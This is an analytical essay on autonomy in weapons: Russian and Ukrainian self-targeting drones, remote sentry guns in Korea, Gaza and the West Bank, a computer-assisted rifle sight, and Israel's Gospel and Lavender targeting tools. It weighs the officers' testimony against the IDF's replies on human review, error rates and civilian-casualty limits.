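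Specialists could reasonably disagree about whether the software selected a target. One reading is that the station was the target and the software chose only where to hit it, much as an anti-ship missile may aim for a particular part of a hull. Another is that the target was a propane tank, and the software could choose among several tanks, or anything else on its list, without anyone's approval. The second reading fits the Red Cross definition better, because what the sensor detected would determine which object the drone struck. How much freedom the software had depends on details that the published accounts don't give, such as the size of the area it searched, the other kinds of object on its list and what the drone would have done if it had found no tank.

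Bondar's research on Russian drones is more restrained than some of the coverage. According to Newsbeast's Greek report *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*, Bondar found that the technology gives a weapon more independence on the battlefield but does not make it fully autonomous at every stage of an operation. In Zaporizhzhia, people chose the site, set the route and launched the drone, and software handled the last stage.

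### Ukraine's "Terminator" drones

Ukraine may have left that part to software before Russia did. In June 2026 Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told New Scientist that Ukraine had tested fully autonomous drones against Russian soldiers about two years earlier. *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that he made the claim at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy.

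*Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, a report by the Ukrainian broadcaster Channel 24, gives his account in more detail. Ten quadcopters flew to an area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine, and switched to a "Terminator" mode in which they searched for targets and attacked them. The drones had no link to an operator and sent back no video. He said they would destroy everything they found there. Piloted drones later flew over the area and found what he described as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

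If the account is right, these drones were under much less human control than the Molniya seems to have been in Zaporizhzhia. People chose an area, and the software attacked what it found there, including soldiers. Software used this way would have to distinguish a fighting soldier from one who was wounded or trying to surrender, and Kokhanovskyy's description does not suggest that it was designed to.

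The evidence for the deaths is thin. No one has published video of the attacks, and people inferred the result from what they saw on the ground afterwards. That stretch of the front was full of artillery and other drones, so bodies and a wrecked truck do not show which weapon hit them. Pictures taken just before the test would help, but none are public. Kokhanovskyy also sells drones. People nevertheless stated the claim more firmly as it spread. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) wrote that a manufacturer had "confirmed" the killings and that two soldiers died, though it added "if true". Two months later, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treated the test as unconfirmed and said it would be the first publicly reported use of its kind against people. News outlets had made much the same claim about the Kargu-2 in 2021.

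The test apparently remained a one-off, and there are practical as well as legal reasons for that. UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових*, which relays a report by the technology site Ars Technica, notes that such drones risk attacking friendly troops or civilians and that preventing this takes careful planning. Nobody has shown that autonomous drones hit more of the right targets than a pilot would.

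### Fedorov and the official position

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister from January 2026 until his dismissal in July, argued more openly for autonomous weapons than any other senior official in Kyiv. In May he told Kramer that they were "the new nuclear weapons" and that countries that had them would be safe. He expected robots to do all the fighting one day and thought the risks of AI in weapons were "not as high as you think".

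Fedorov's plans rested on a serious argument about saving soldiers' lives. Russia has far more soldiers, and Ukraine loses people holding trenches that machines could watch. NV's *Robotics will inevitably reshape warfare, Fedorov says* reports an interview published on 31 July in which he said of robots and drones, "That is how we preserve the lives of our soldiers." He also said that drones caused about 95 per cent of Russian losses along the front. That figure supports the use of drones in general, nearly all of which have pilots, but it is not evidence that software should choose the targets. Some Ukrainian commanders thought his plans had little to do with the reality of the trenches.

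Fedorov was out of office by the time of the July interview. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 16, 2026* (2026) records that several advisers and a senior air-force officer left after his dismissal. He told The New York Times that in recent months Ukraine had tested its own fully autonomous system against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Meduza adds that nobody had reported deaths from those attacks. Fedorov was minister for most of those months and would have been in a position to know about the tests. By the time of the interview he no longer had to follow the ministry's position, and he had promoted such weapons for years.

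Tom's Hardware also reports that he said Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode in 2024. This is valuable support for Kokhanovskyy's account if he knew it first-hand, but he may only have been repeating a story that had been in the press since June, in which case it adds no evidence. The short summary does not make clear which. In 2024 he was the minister for digital affairs, not defence, though he worked closely with drone makers.

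Ukraine's official position is that people decide whether to strike. The defence ministry presents AI as a way to help operators recognise targets and act faster, according to Outlook India. Channel 24 reports that the rules in effect forbid using AI for the final decision to strike. A person has to confirm the attack at the last stage even for the interceptors that Kokhanovskyy now develops against Shaheds, although Shaheds carry no crew. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, of the 21st unmanned systems regiment, said that his unit's drones can lock on to targets and guide themselves over the last metres, but that it does not use drones that select and strike targets without an operator. He was speaking for one regiment, and his statement does not rule out tests of such drones elsewhere.

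The Crimea tests are harder to reconcile with this position, because no person confirms the attack at the last stage when a fully autonomous system picks out a fuel tank or a vehicle. The armed forces may have allowed an exception for tests, or for targets that are objects rather than people, but Fedorov did not explain who approved the tests or on what terms in the remarks reported by Meduza and Tom's Hardware. Ukraine could instead argue that a person made the final decision by choosing the area and the kinds of target before launch, but Russia could then say the same about the drone it sent to the petrol station.

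## Armed guard posts and computer-assisted rifle sights

Governments that put remotely operated guns on their borders say that a person confirms each shot, much as Ukraine says of its drones. But farmers, refugees and protesters come near border fences and checkpoints, where the rules on force are often stricter than at the front. UN principles from 1990 let police kill intentionally only when strictly unavoidable to protect life, while soldiers at war may attack enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat. The draft rules on autonomous weapons that states are negotiating in Geneva do not cover policing.

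### South Korea's SGR-A1

Samsung Techwin and Korea University developed the SGR-A1 to help guard the Demilitarised Zone (DMZ), a strip about 4 kilometres wide between the two Koreas. It is a fixed post armed with a light machine gun that has a range of 800 metres. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) lists three low-light cameras, heat and motion detectors, and pattern-recognition software, which can detect a person two miles away by day and one mile away at night. When the software detects someone, the post can give a spoken warning, and it can recognise signs of surrender such as raised hands.

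Heat and movement show that somebody is there, but not who it is. SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, notes that sentry guns of this type can't distinguish civilians from soldiers. According to Velez-Green, Samsung's engineers programmed the SGR-A1 to treat any human in the DMZ as an enemy. He defends this by arguing that the zone is too heavily fortified for civilians to be there. That is nearly true, but the zone contains a South Korean farming village, and North Koreans occasionally cross it to defect. In July 2025, South Korea's military said its soldiers had spent about 20 hours guiding one such man to safety.

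Sources disagree about whether the gun could fire by itself. The leader of Samsung's team said in 2007 that a human should make "the ultimate decision about shooting". Velez-Green infers from this that the robot could make the decision too, but the word "should" is weak support for that. He also cites stronger evidence, a report that California Polytechnic State University wrote for the US Office of Naval Research, which describes an autonomous firing function. Samsung denied that the gun could fire by itself, saying that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button. In 2010 its spokesman said that the robots "cannot automatically fire".

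Human Rights Watch (2012), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, also described a gun that fires if a human gives the command. SIPRI adds that each post reportedly needed at least two people, an operator and a commander. Velez-Green concludes that outsiders cannot be sure whether the gun had an automatic mode, and notes that neither Samsung nor South Korea could easily have admitted to one after the bad press about "killer robots".

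A guard post has less need for an automatic mode than a ship does. Someone walking straight towards the post at 1.5 metres a second would take about 27 minutes to get from two miles away to within range of the gun. At night, with detection at one mile, it would take about nine. Hills and trees would shorten these times, but an operator would often still have minutes to look at the video and talk to the intruder. Velez-Green argues for automatic fire based on harder cases, such as snipers, or waves of attackers at several points who overwhelm the few operators. Such attacks might well happen in an invasion, but a setting meant for an invasion would be dangerous on an ordinary night when the only intruder is a defector.

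Accounts of the gun's deployment conflict. StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2008) reports that South Korea halted plans to replace some guards with sensors and armed robots because the sensors had failed to detect people crossing during a year-long test. In July 2010 a defence ministry spokesman said the military was testing such robots along the border. Agence France-Presse's *S. Korea Deploys Sentry Robot Along N. Korea Border* (2010) adds, citing the Yonhap news agency, that the army had installed one unit at a guard post in the central DMZ, at a cost of about $330,000.

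SIPRI says that South Korea's army never fielded the SGR-A1 in the DMZ because the 1953 armistice prohibits weapons there. That reasoning is weak, since both Koreas have kept armed guard posts in the zone for decades. Accounts of where the gun was deployed may differ by only a short distance, as some 2010 reports placed the guns just outside the zone's southern boundary. SIPRI also says that South Korea tried the gun in Iraq and Afghanistan and had retired it by 2017. No public account describes an SGR-A1 shooting anyone.

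### The guns on the Gaza fence

Israel has used its sentry guns for much longer. Rafael, the maker of Iron Dome, completed the system in 2007 under the name Sentry Tech, and the Israeli military calls it "Roeh-Yoreh", or "See-Shoot". The National's *Israel paves the way for killing by remote control* describes young women soldiers in a distant operations room using a joystick to aim and fire machine guns, which are mounted on watchtowers every few hundred metres along the fence. According to SIPRI, the system alerts an operator when it detects a person and does nothing more by itself. The operator takes over, can warn the person through a loudspeaker, and decides whether to fire.

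A reporter for Michigan Public's *The View Of Gaza, On 24/7 Video* (2016) visited one of the control rooms, at the Nahal Oz base. Each soldier watched three screens, each showing five views. If someone came too close to the fence, a soldier marked the spot with a red diamond, which set off a siren and put the location on a shared map. From the fence, a couple of miles away, the reporter saw a farmer with a tractor and a man sitting by a motorcycle, whom a soldier identified as a member of Hamas. Telling them apart took local knowledge that heat and motion sensors don't supply.

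Early on 7 October 2023, Hamas destroyed much of this system within minutes. Its drones bombed remote-controlled guns and communication towers, and its snipers shot out cameras, according to The Times of Israel's *Years of subterfuge, high-tech barrier paralyzed*. Stars and Stripes (2023) reports that such drones cost as little as $6,500 each and that the fence cost $1 billion. Hamas said it used 35 drones in the first strike, according to Ynetnews' *Step-by-step*, but experts who analysed the footage for The Spokesman-Review counted more than 100. The attackers then broke through the fence in about 30 places and killed more than 1,200 people that day.

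The guns' operators were also under attack. About 60 gunmen stormed Nahal Oz at 6:45 and reached its command centre 20 minutes later, according to the military inquiry summarised in Ynetnews' *Minute by minute*. An observer at another base said the attackers had shot at the cameras until she and her colleagues could no longer see the border.

To stay "in the loop", the operator of a remote gun therefore needs a working camera, a working link and a safe place to sit, and Hamas attacked all three. The Middle East Institute notes that Hamas also dropped explosives on the generators of communication towers and jammed the local headquarters. Israeli commanders had few troops nearby. JNS's *IDF stopped monitoring Hamas handheld radios among other intel failures* cites a New York Times finding that senior officers had expected the wall, the surveillance and the guns to reduce the need for soldiers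 at the border bases.

Guns that could fire on their own after the link failed would have helped only where both the gun and its sensors had survived. They would also have needed some way to recognise that an invasion was under way, because there are farmers near the same fence on other days. The risk of losing the link is also the argument for putting software on drones in Ukraine.

More autonomy would not have solved an earlier problem either. In the months before the attack, the women who watched the screens reported militants driving trucks and motorcycles near the fence and apparently training to cross it. Their superiors dismissed the warnings, according to *How Israel failed to anticipate Hamas*, which The Christian Science Monitor published in 2025 after the army and the security service had reported on their failures. The observers had the evidence and plenty of time, but no authority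 to act on it beyond their own stretch of fence.

### A rifle that waits for the shot

The Israeli company Smart Shooter makes SMASH, a sight that gives a computer partial control over the trigger of an ordinary rifle. The soldier picks a target through the sight and presses a button to mark it. Image-processing software then tracks the target as it moves. The soldier holds the trigger down, but the rifle does not fire until the computer predicts a hit. The soldier can cancel the shot by releasing the trigger.

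The computer mainly corrects for the target's movement and the unsteadiness of the soldier's hands. A bullet that averages 800 metres a second takes a quarter of a second to travel 200 metres. In that time a walking person moves about 40 centimetres and a drone flying at 15 metres a second moves nearly 4 metres, so the rifle has to point ahead of the target by that much. If the soldier's hands shift the barrel by a thousandth of a radian, about a twentieth of a degree, the bullet lands 20 centimetres to one side at that distance. The computer waits until the wandering barrel points at the right spot.

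The soldier decides whether to shoot and at whom or what. The computer times the shot, usually within a second or so after the soldier pulls the trigger, and withholds it if no good moment comes. This is not an autonomous weapon in the Red Cross sense, because a person selected the target. It resembles the software that holds a target for a drone pilot, except that the soldier can stop the attack until the bullet leaves the barrel. The soldier has to keep paying attention while holding the trigger down, because a person who raises their hands in that second still matches the image the software is following. Better aim also makes a mistaken choice of target more deadly.

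The company's remote version, the Smash Hopper, gives software a larger role. According to Lappin's *Smart Shooter announces lightweight remote weapon station*, it holds an assault rifle on a 15-kilogram mount that a soldier operates from a distance, and it detects targets automatically. The software may propose a target, which the soldier then accepts or ignores on a screen.

Israel's defence ministry ordered 2,250 of the company's rifle sights in 2018, according to Who Profits, an Israeli research centre that tracks companies involved in the occupation. The British Army bought 225 in 2023 for £4.6 million, and in 2025 the company announced a $13 million order from the US Army. Both armies wanted the sights mainly to shoot down small drones. This use is the easiest to defend, because a drone has nobody on board and is hard to hit without computer assistance.

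### Hebron and al-Arub

In September 2022 the Israeli military installed a remote-controlled Smart Shooter system above a checkpoint on Shuhada Street in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank. AURDIP's *Israeli Army Installs Remote-control Crowd Dispersal System at Hebron Flashpoint*, a repost of a Haaretz report, says that the system could fire stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets, but that the army said it would use only sponge-tipped bullets during the pilot. The military's statement, IDF's *New Remote-Controlled System for Non-Lethal Means* (2022), says that the system does not include live fire and that a trained soldier fully controls it and visually marks the person to hit. It adds that the Hebron system was not yet in operational use.

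According to the same statement, dated 7 October 2022, the military was still examining where it might deploy the system. A day earlier, an Associated Press photographer had taken pictures of two such turrets above the al-Arub refugee camp, further north. Residents said the turrets had repeatedly drenched the camp in tear gas and fired without warning, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022). A 19-year-old student called the gun "even faster than the soldiers". Speed alone doesn't show that software was choosing people, because an operator with a tracking sight would also be fast.

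Smart Shooter's chief executive, Michal Mor, said that a person always selects the target and the ammunition, and that soldiers could monitor individuals in a crowd and lock the turret onto specific body parts. The military argues that this lets soldiers aim at less sensitive areas and spare bystanders. Paul Scharre, a former US Army sniper who studies such weapons, agreed that better aim and less emotion could reduce violence. The Israeli rights group B'Tselem replied that even sponge bullets can kill. Neither side has published figures on injuries from the turrets that would help settle the disagreement.

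The ban on live rounds is a rule about what the army loads rather than a technical limit, since the same company sells a remote mount for assault rifles. Issa Amro, a Palestinian activist in Hebron, objected that the army was testing weapons on civilians and that nobody would be accountable if something went wrong.

### The Dallas police robot

On 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers in Dallas and then barricaded himself inside a college building. After negotiations failed, officers put about a pound of explosive on a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him by remote control and detonated the charge. Many news outlets reported that this was the first time US police had used a robot to kill someone.

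Officers knew who Johnson was, chose to kill him, steered the robot and decided when to set off the explosive. They had hours to consider it, far longer than the crew of a Patriot battery or the pilot of an FPV drone. Because people made these decisions, the robot was closer to a remote-controlled tool than to a self-targeting weapon such as the Harpy.

The killing was still controversial, for reasons that have little to do with autonomy. The police chief, David Brown, said any other option would have exposed his officers to grave danger. Critics asked whether a cornered suspect was still an imminent threat if police could send a machine in their place. A grand jury declined to charge the officers. San Francisco also debated when police may kill from a distance. In November 2022 its supervisors voted to let police use remote-controlled robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed it a week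 later after protests.

### How much autonomy is in use

The clearest case of an autonomous border gun is the Super aEgis II, a turret made by another South Korean company, DODAAM. The company designed it to detect, challenge and shoot people without an operator, and New Atlas described it as able to run in a "fully autonomous mode". According to SIPRI, prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards. DODAAM then added a mode in which an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and give the command to fire. It also kept a mode in which the operator can only override the gun and another with no live supervision. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates reportedly bought the turret to protect air bases and other sites.

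DODAAM said that all its customers used the mode with the password. They had good reason to, because someone near an air base's fence may be a lost driver. But DODAAM is the seller, and its statement is about a decade old.

SIPRI reports that scholars disagree on whether the unsupervised mode could ever be lawful. Some argue that it couldn't, because the gun can't recognise civilians or weigh the harm to them. Others argue that it could in an area where nobody would expect civilians, such as the DMZ, although few borders are that empty.

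As of autumn 2026, no police force or border guard is publicly known to have killed anyone with a weapon that selected its own target. Ukrainian investigators say they found a target list in Russian drone code that year, but no one has published comparable evidence about a border gun. Several of these guns belong to secretive armies, so this lack of public evidence is less reassuring than an inspection of the guns' settings and firing logs would be.

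## Target lists in Gaza: the Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli intelligence officers who prepared air strikes on Gaza after October 2023 worked from data, often on targets that software had proposed, whereas a soldier operating a remote gun on the Gaza fence sees the person in the sights. Most of what the public knows about this practice comes from unnamed officers who spoke to +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject much of what these officers say.

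### Three tools

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. It combines many kinds of intelligence and points analysts to places that an armed group may be using. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023, draws on accounts from seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. One of them said that a person looks at each target before an attack but "need not spend a lot of time" on it.

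According to the officers, Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. "Where's Daddy?" tracks the phones of people already on a target list and alerts an officer when one of those people seems to have come home.

All three are decision-support systems. Even Human Rights Watch, which strongly criticises them, says that they are not autonomous weapons.

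The tools mattered because the army used to run out of targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the military had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, while its AI-assisted targeting division produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021. The IDF said it struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, or about 430 a day. In the 2014 war it struck about 100 to 120 a day, and intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the air force ran out of targets of military value after three weeks.

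Software explains only part of the faster pace, because the army also changed what it was willing to hit. By its own count, about half the targets in the first five days were "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings. The officers said the army attacks these mainly to make civilians put pressure on Hamas, while the air force said each contained a legitimate military target. The Gospel may help find such buildings, but commanders decided to bomb them.

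### How Lavender scores a person

The officers' accounts don't cover which data Lavender uses or how it weighs them. The best technical clues come from a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then head of the signals-intelligence Unit 8200, and a February 2023 lecture by the unit's head of data science and AI. The lecturer described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the army first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology.

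The method is called positive-unlabelled learning. The software gets records of people the army already considers militants, and records of everyone else, which aren't labelled as militant or civilian. It looks for features common in the first group and then searches for them in the second. Sariel's examples include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phone or address. Woodcock and Rehak's interview about their research paper on Lavender, *'Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system'* (2026), lists other data that Israel holds on Gaza's residents, such as payments and family ties.

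In a common version of the method, the software estimates the chance *q* that a person with certain features is on the army's list of known militants. It then divides *q* by *c*, the share of all militants who are on the list. Suppose one militant in three is on the list, and so are 20 per cent of the people with a certain pattern of calls. The estimated chance that a person with this pattern is a militant is then 0.20 ÷ 0.33, or about 60 per cent.

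This works only if the known militants are a fair sample of all militants, and in Gaza they probably weren't. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. If Lavender learned mainly from more prominent members, it may have been poor at recognising the junior ones it was supposed to find. A source who had worked with the data scientists said the training data also included civil defence workers, labelled as Hamas operatives. Such labels would make the software give higher scores to people who live and work like civil defence workers.

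The war probably made some features less useful, such as frequent changes of address. Moving often may be a little suspicious in peacetime, but within two months the United Nations counted 1.7 million displaced people in Gaza, out of a population of 2.3 million. Nobody outside the military knows whether Lavender used this feature or whether the engineers adjusted it, though the Guardian reports that Unit 8200 refined the algorithm in the first weeks of the war.

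People set the threshold score above which someone goes on a list. B. said that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days when it ran short of targets, and that a looser definition brought in police officers and civil defence staff. So the commanders who set the threshold may have had more influence on who died than the analysts who later looked at individual names.

### From score to strike

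+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), by the journalist Yuval Abraham, describes the process using testimony from six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting tools. Abraham also gave this testimony to The Guardian, so The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) reports the same six officers' accounts and does not independently confirm them.

In earlier wars, the officers said, the army targeted only senior commanders in their homes. An intelligence officer had to cross-check the evidence that a man was a senior commander, find out where he lived and establish when he was there. After the attack of 7 October 2023, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever his rank. It then needed tens of thousands of names, including those of many men it knew little about.

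About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had picked, and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without asking why the software had chosen someone or looking at the raw intelligence. Four of the officers said the list had about 37,000 names at its peak.

The officers said the only human check left for junior targets was to confirm that the person was a man. The armed wings have no women, so if Lavender marked a woman as a target, it was probably wrong. B., who called himself "a stamp of approval", said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and that it didn't take long to tell a man's voice from a woman's.

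An officer then entered the name in a tracking system such as "Where's Daddy?". The officers said the army preferred to strike men at home, often at night, because the software could easily link a person to a family house. One of them had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks was falling, which he said seemed in retrospect like a serious decision.

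When the alert came, staff compared the number of civilians the strike was likely to kill with a limit. Three officers said that, to save expensive bombs, the army used only unguided ones against junior targets, and that these brought down the whole house. Abraham also reports that some strikes hit a house after the target had left, because nobody had checked in real time that he was still there.

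Some of the officers defended the system. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and added that he, like everyone there, had lost people on 7 October. Another thought that junior militants were not worth an analyst's time and that the army had to accept the margin of error. The officers also agreed with the IDF that Hamas ran tunnels under hospitals and kept military assets among civilians.

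The officers' accounts differ somewhat on timing. One officer, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. Others said that the army approved wholesale use of Lavender about two weeks in and that the list of people to track kept growing for weeks afterwards. Officers in different units may have seen different parts of the campaign. But if E. is right about the whole army, far fewer people died in strikes based on unchecked Lavender scores than one might infer from the figure of 37,000.

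### Twenty seconds each

Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. One analyst working eight hours a day could do it in 26 days. A more careful review would take far longer but might still be feasible.

| Time per name | Total for 37,000 names | Time for 100 analysts working 8 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | About 2 hours |
| 15 minutes | 9,250 hours | About 12 days |
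| 2 hours | 74,000 hours | About 3 months |

Kochavi said the army's targeting division had hundreds of officers and soldiers. A hundred of them could have spent 15 minutes on every name in less than two weeks, or finished sooner by reviewing only the people the army was about to strike. They had other work to do, and 15 minutes may not be enough to examine the intelligence on somebody the army had never tracked. But B. said he did "dozens" of checks a day, and 60 checks of 20 seconds take only 20 minutes. The short checks look more like a decision about how much care a junior target deserved than an unavoidable result of the workload.

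The widely quoted 20-second figure comes from only one source in +972's account, B., who was describing his own routine. More than one officer, however, said that the only check was on the target's sex. Nobody has published logs that show how long other analysts took.

A longer look would not have helped if the analyst was still checking only that the target was a man. B. remembered that the most common mistake happened when a Hamas member gave his phone to a son, a brother or another man, so the voice on the phone was male but belonged to the wrong person.

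### What a 10 per cent error rate means

If 10 per cent of the 37,000 names were wrong, 3,700 people did not belong on the list. Not everyone on the list was struck, so 3,700 is not an estimate of wrongful deaths. The IDF's 15,000 targets in the first 35 days included tunnels, rocket launchers and high-rises as well as people. One officer described having "another 36,000 waiting" when a strike fell through. The number of people on the list whom the army killed, or tried to kill, is not public.

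The 10 per cent error rate comes from the officers' account of the sample. If the army checked 300 names, chance alone could put that figure off by about 3.4 percentage points either way, so a list of 37,000 could contain roughly 2,400 to 5,000 mistakes.

Whether the result applied to the later list matters more than the margin. The staff checked the sample about two weeks into the war, and the threshold kept changing. Before the war, Israeli and US estimates put the military wing of Hamas at 25,000 to 30,000 people, according to The Guardian. Ninety per cent of 37,000 is 33,300, which is above the top of that range. Islamic Jihad's fighters would account for some of the difference, and the estimates may have been too low. But more likely, the list at its longest was less accurate than the sample, or "affiliated with Hamas" included people who did not fight.

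A very small error rate among civilians can produce a list like this. About 2.27 million people in Gaza did not belong to Hamas's military wing. If Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 of them, its error rate among them was about one in 600. The wrong names still made up a tenth of the list, because militants were such a small share of the population. Patriot crews in 2003 had the same problem with friendly aircraft.

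B. and his colleagues treated mistakes "statistically", as one of them put it. This is a sensible way to judge a method for sorting records, and an army may also use it to decide where analysts should look first. But it is a bad basis for attacking an individual, because the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that each target is lawful, and to treat a person as a civilian when there is doubt.

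### Permitted deaths, and how the army counted people

Under the law of proportionality, an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. B. remembered the limit falling to five after the first week and then rising again. The lower limit, B. said, made it hard to attack a man whose whole family was home. The officers said that for some senior commanders the army authorised more than 100 civilian deaths per strike.

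The New York Times' *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (December 2024) corroborated earlier reports through a separate investigation. It found that officers could risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike and up to 500 in a day, though the daily limit lasted only a few days, according to a summary in Common Dreams' *Israel Accused of Using AI to Pick Iran Targets* (2026). At about 430 targets a day, a limit of 500 allows an average of just over one civilian life risked per target. If each strike risked 20 lives, the army would have reached the daily limit after 25 strikes.

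The effect of a limit on civilian casualties depends on how accurately the IDF estimates the number of people in a building. According to Just Security, an American website on law and national security, the IDF compared phone and Wi-Fi use in the neighbourhood with the level before the war to estimate what share of residents remained. It then assumed that the same share remained in the building. If ten people used to live in a house and half the neighbourhood had left, the estimate was five.

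But families tend to leave together. A house with one family of ten probably held ten people or none, and five was only the average of the two. That average was also too low for the houses the army wanted to hit, because "Where's Daddy?" sent its alert when a man came home, and a house the father returns to at night is more likely than its neighbours to hold the rest of his family. Displaced relatives may have moved in as well. With the electricity cut off, dead phones would have made a neighbourhood look emptier than it was.

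In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data in the source code of the IDF's evacuation website, apparently published there by mistake. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and included population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the military used the data for, but the data resembled the population monitoring system that Israeli officers had shown to journalists.

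Lawyers objected to fixed limits on civilian deaths even if the count was right. Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, told The Guardian that 15 civilian deaths might be proportionate in some strikes, but that an army could not set a number for a whole category of targets and assume every strike within it was lawful. Peter Gersten, an American general who helped run the air campaign against Islamic State, said in 2021 that the usual limit for a low-level commander had been zero. He needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15.

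### The military's reply

The IDF answered in a statement to The Guardian in 2024 and in a longer account that it last updated on 19 October 2026. In the statement, it says that what the newspaper called a system is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, and not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. The IDF adds that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives", or one that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

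In its longer account, the IDF (2024) says that an intelligence analyst identifies each target, and that the rules require a trained person to do this. An analyst using the Gospel must examine the basis of the software's suggestion and consider other relevant information. An authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike, after hearing from other professionals. The army must weigh the expected military advantage against the expected civilian harm before each strike, not once for a category of strikes.

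The IDF says that the Gospel suggests objects for analysts to examine and that Lavender organises existing information. It says neither may be the only basis for a target, and that both make mistakes less likely because analysts can see more of the relevant intelligence. In a Washington Post report carried by the NZ Herald, the military says the tools have, "if anything", reduced harm to civilians.

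There is a reasonable argument for this, since an analyst who must search a dozen archives by hand will miss things, including evidence that a man left Hamas years ago or that a building is now a clinic. A tool that brings the records together could save lives if the analyst then reads them, but otherwise it could help the army kill more people faster. The military has published no figures on how long analysts spent on a target or how many suggestions they rejected, so outsiders can't tell how often analysts followed the process it describes.

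### Where the accounts conflict

Some of the IDF's and the officers' claims contradict each other, but others can both be true, because the IDF mostly describes its rules and the officers describe what they did. For example, a directive can require a careful check even if officers spend only 20 seconds on it. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, finds the accounts at least partly consistent and argues that the important question is what analysts did after the software's initial screening.

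| Question | The officers | The IDF | Could both be right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a person approve each target? | Yes, often as a formality | Yes, at several stages | Yes |
| Did an analyst examine the evidence? | The army did not require it for junior targets | Its directives always require it | Only if a wartime instruction departed from the directives |
| Did software predict who was a militant? | Yes, Lavender scored almost everyone | No, the IDF has no such AI system | No |
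| Did the army judge civilian harm strike by strike? | No, it used fixed limits for junior targets | Its procedures require it | Only if practice departed from the procedures |
| Was there a list of people to kill? | Yes, with up to 37,000 names | No, Lavender is a database | Perhaps, if officers used the database as a list |

The officers and the IDF disagree about whether the army required analysts to examine the evidence, not only about whether analysts did so. The officers say that the army, after a test, gave them permission to skip the examination. If so, somebody issued an instruction, in writing or aloud, that contradicted the directive. The IDF's account is incompatible with such an instruction.

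The military's position on prediction is hard to reconcile with what its own people have said. The Unit 8200 lecturer said of his tool, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." He also said that people make the final decisions, but ranking people by how closely they resemble known militants is still a prediction about who is a militant. The IDF could reply that it no longer used the tool, or that a separate program produced the scores and Lavender only stored them, but it has not publicly offered either explanation.

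The IDF has also changed its description of the Gospel. On 2 November 2023 it said that the system allowed "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". In an updated account, it says that the Gospel cannot select or generate targets on its own. The two statements may both be true if the first used "targets" loosely to mean suggestions that an analyst still had to check. The army made the first statement when it was publicising its speed, and the second after critics had asked who was checking the system's output.

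The military also says that media reports accused it of letting AI "autonomously select strike targets", and calls this completely false. But the officers said that people authorised the strikes and had stopped examining the software's choices, so proof that a person always approved the target would not refute them.

### What later evidence adds

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, cautions that outsiders can't fully judge the claims unless the IDF gives them access to the systems. When the first reports on the Gospel appeared, RUSI doubted that any army would trust AI with such a broad role. Later testimony about Lavender weakened that argument, because officers said the army had tested the software on a sample and then trusted it.

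The New York Times investigation is the strongest support for the officers' accounts. It reports that Israel used up much of its prewar database of vetted targets within days, then adopted an unproven system that used AI to find new ones at a vast scale. It also found that the army sometimes struck several hours after it had last located the target, which fits the officers' accounts of bombs hitting houses the target had left. The investigation does not establish how long each analyst spent on a name.

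Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool that does what "Where's Daddy?" reportedly does, but did not confirm how it works. Its main technical objection is that a phone's location is too imprecise, and the link between a phone and its owner too weak, to justify a strike. Phone masts place a handset within an area rather than a room, and people in a war lend, lose and swap their phones. The organisation also argues that positive-unlabelled learning is unsuitable for picking military targets because it involves too much guesswork about people whose status nobody has confirmed. This objection is persuasive if analysts rely on the score alone, but less so if they then gather real evidence about each person.

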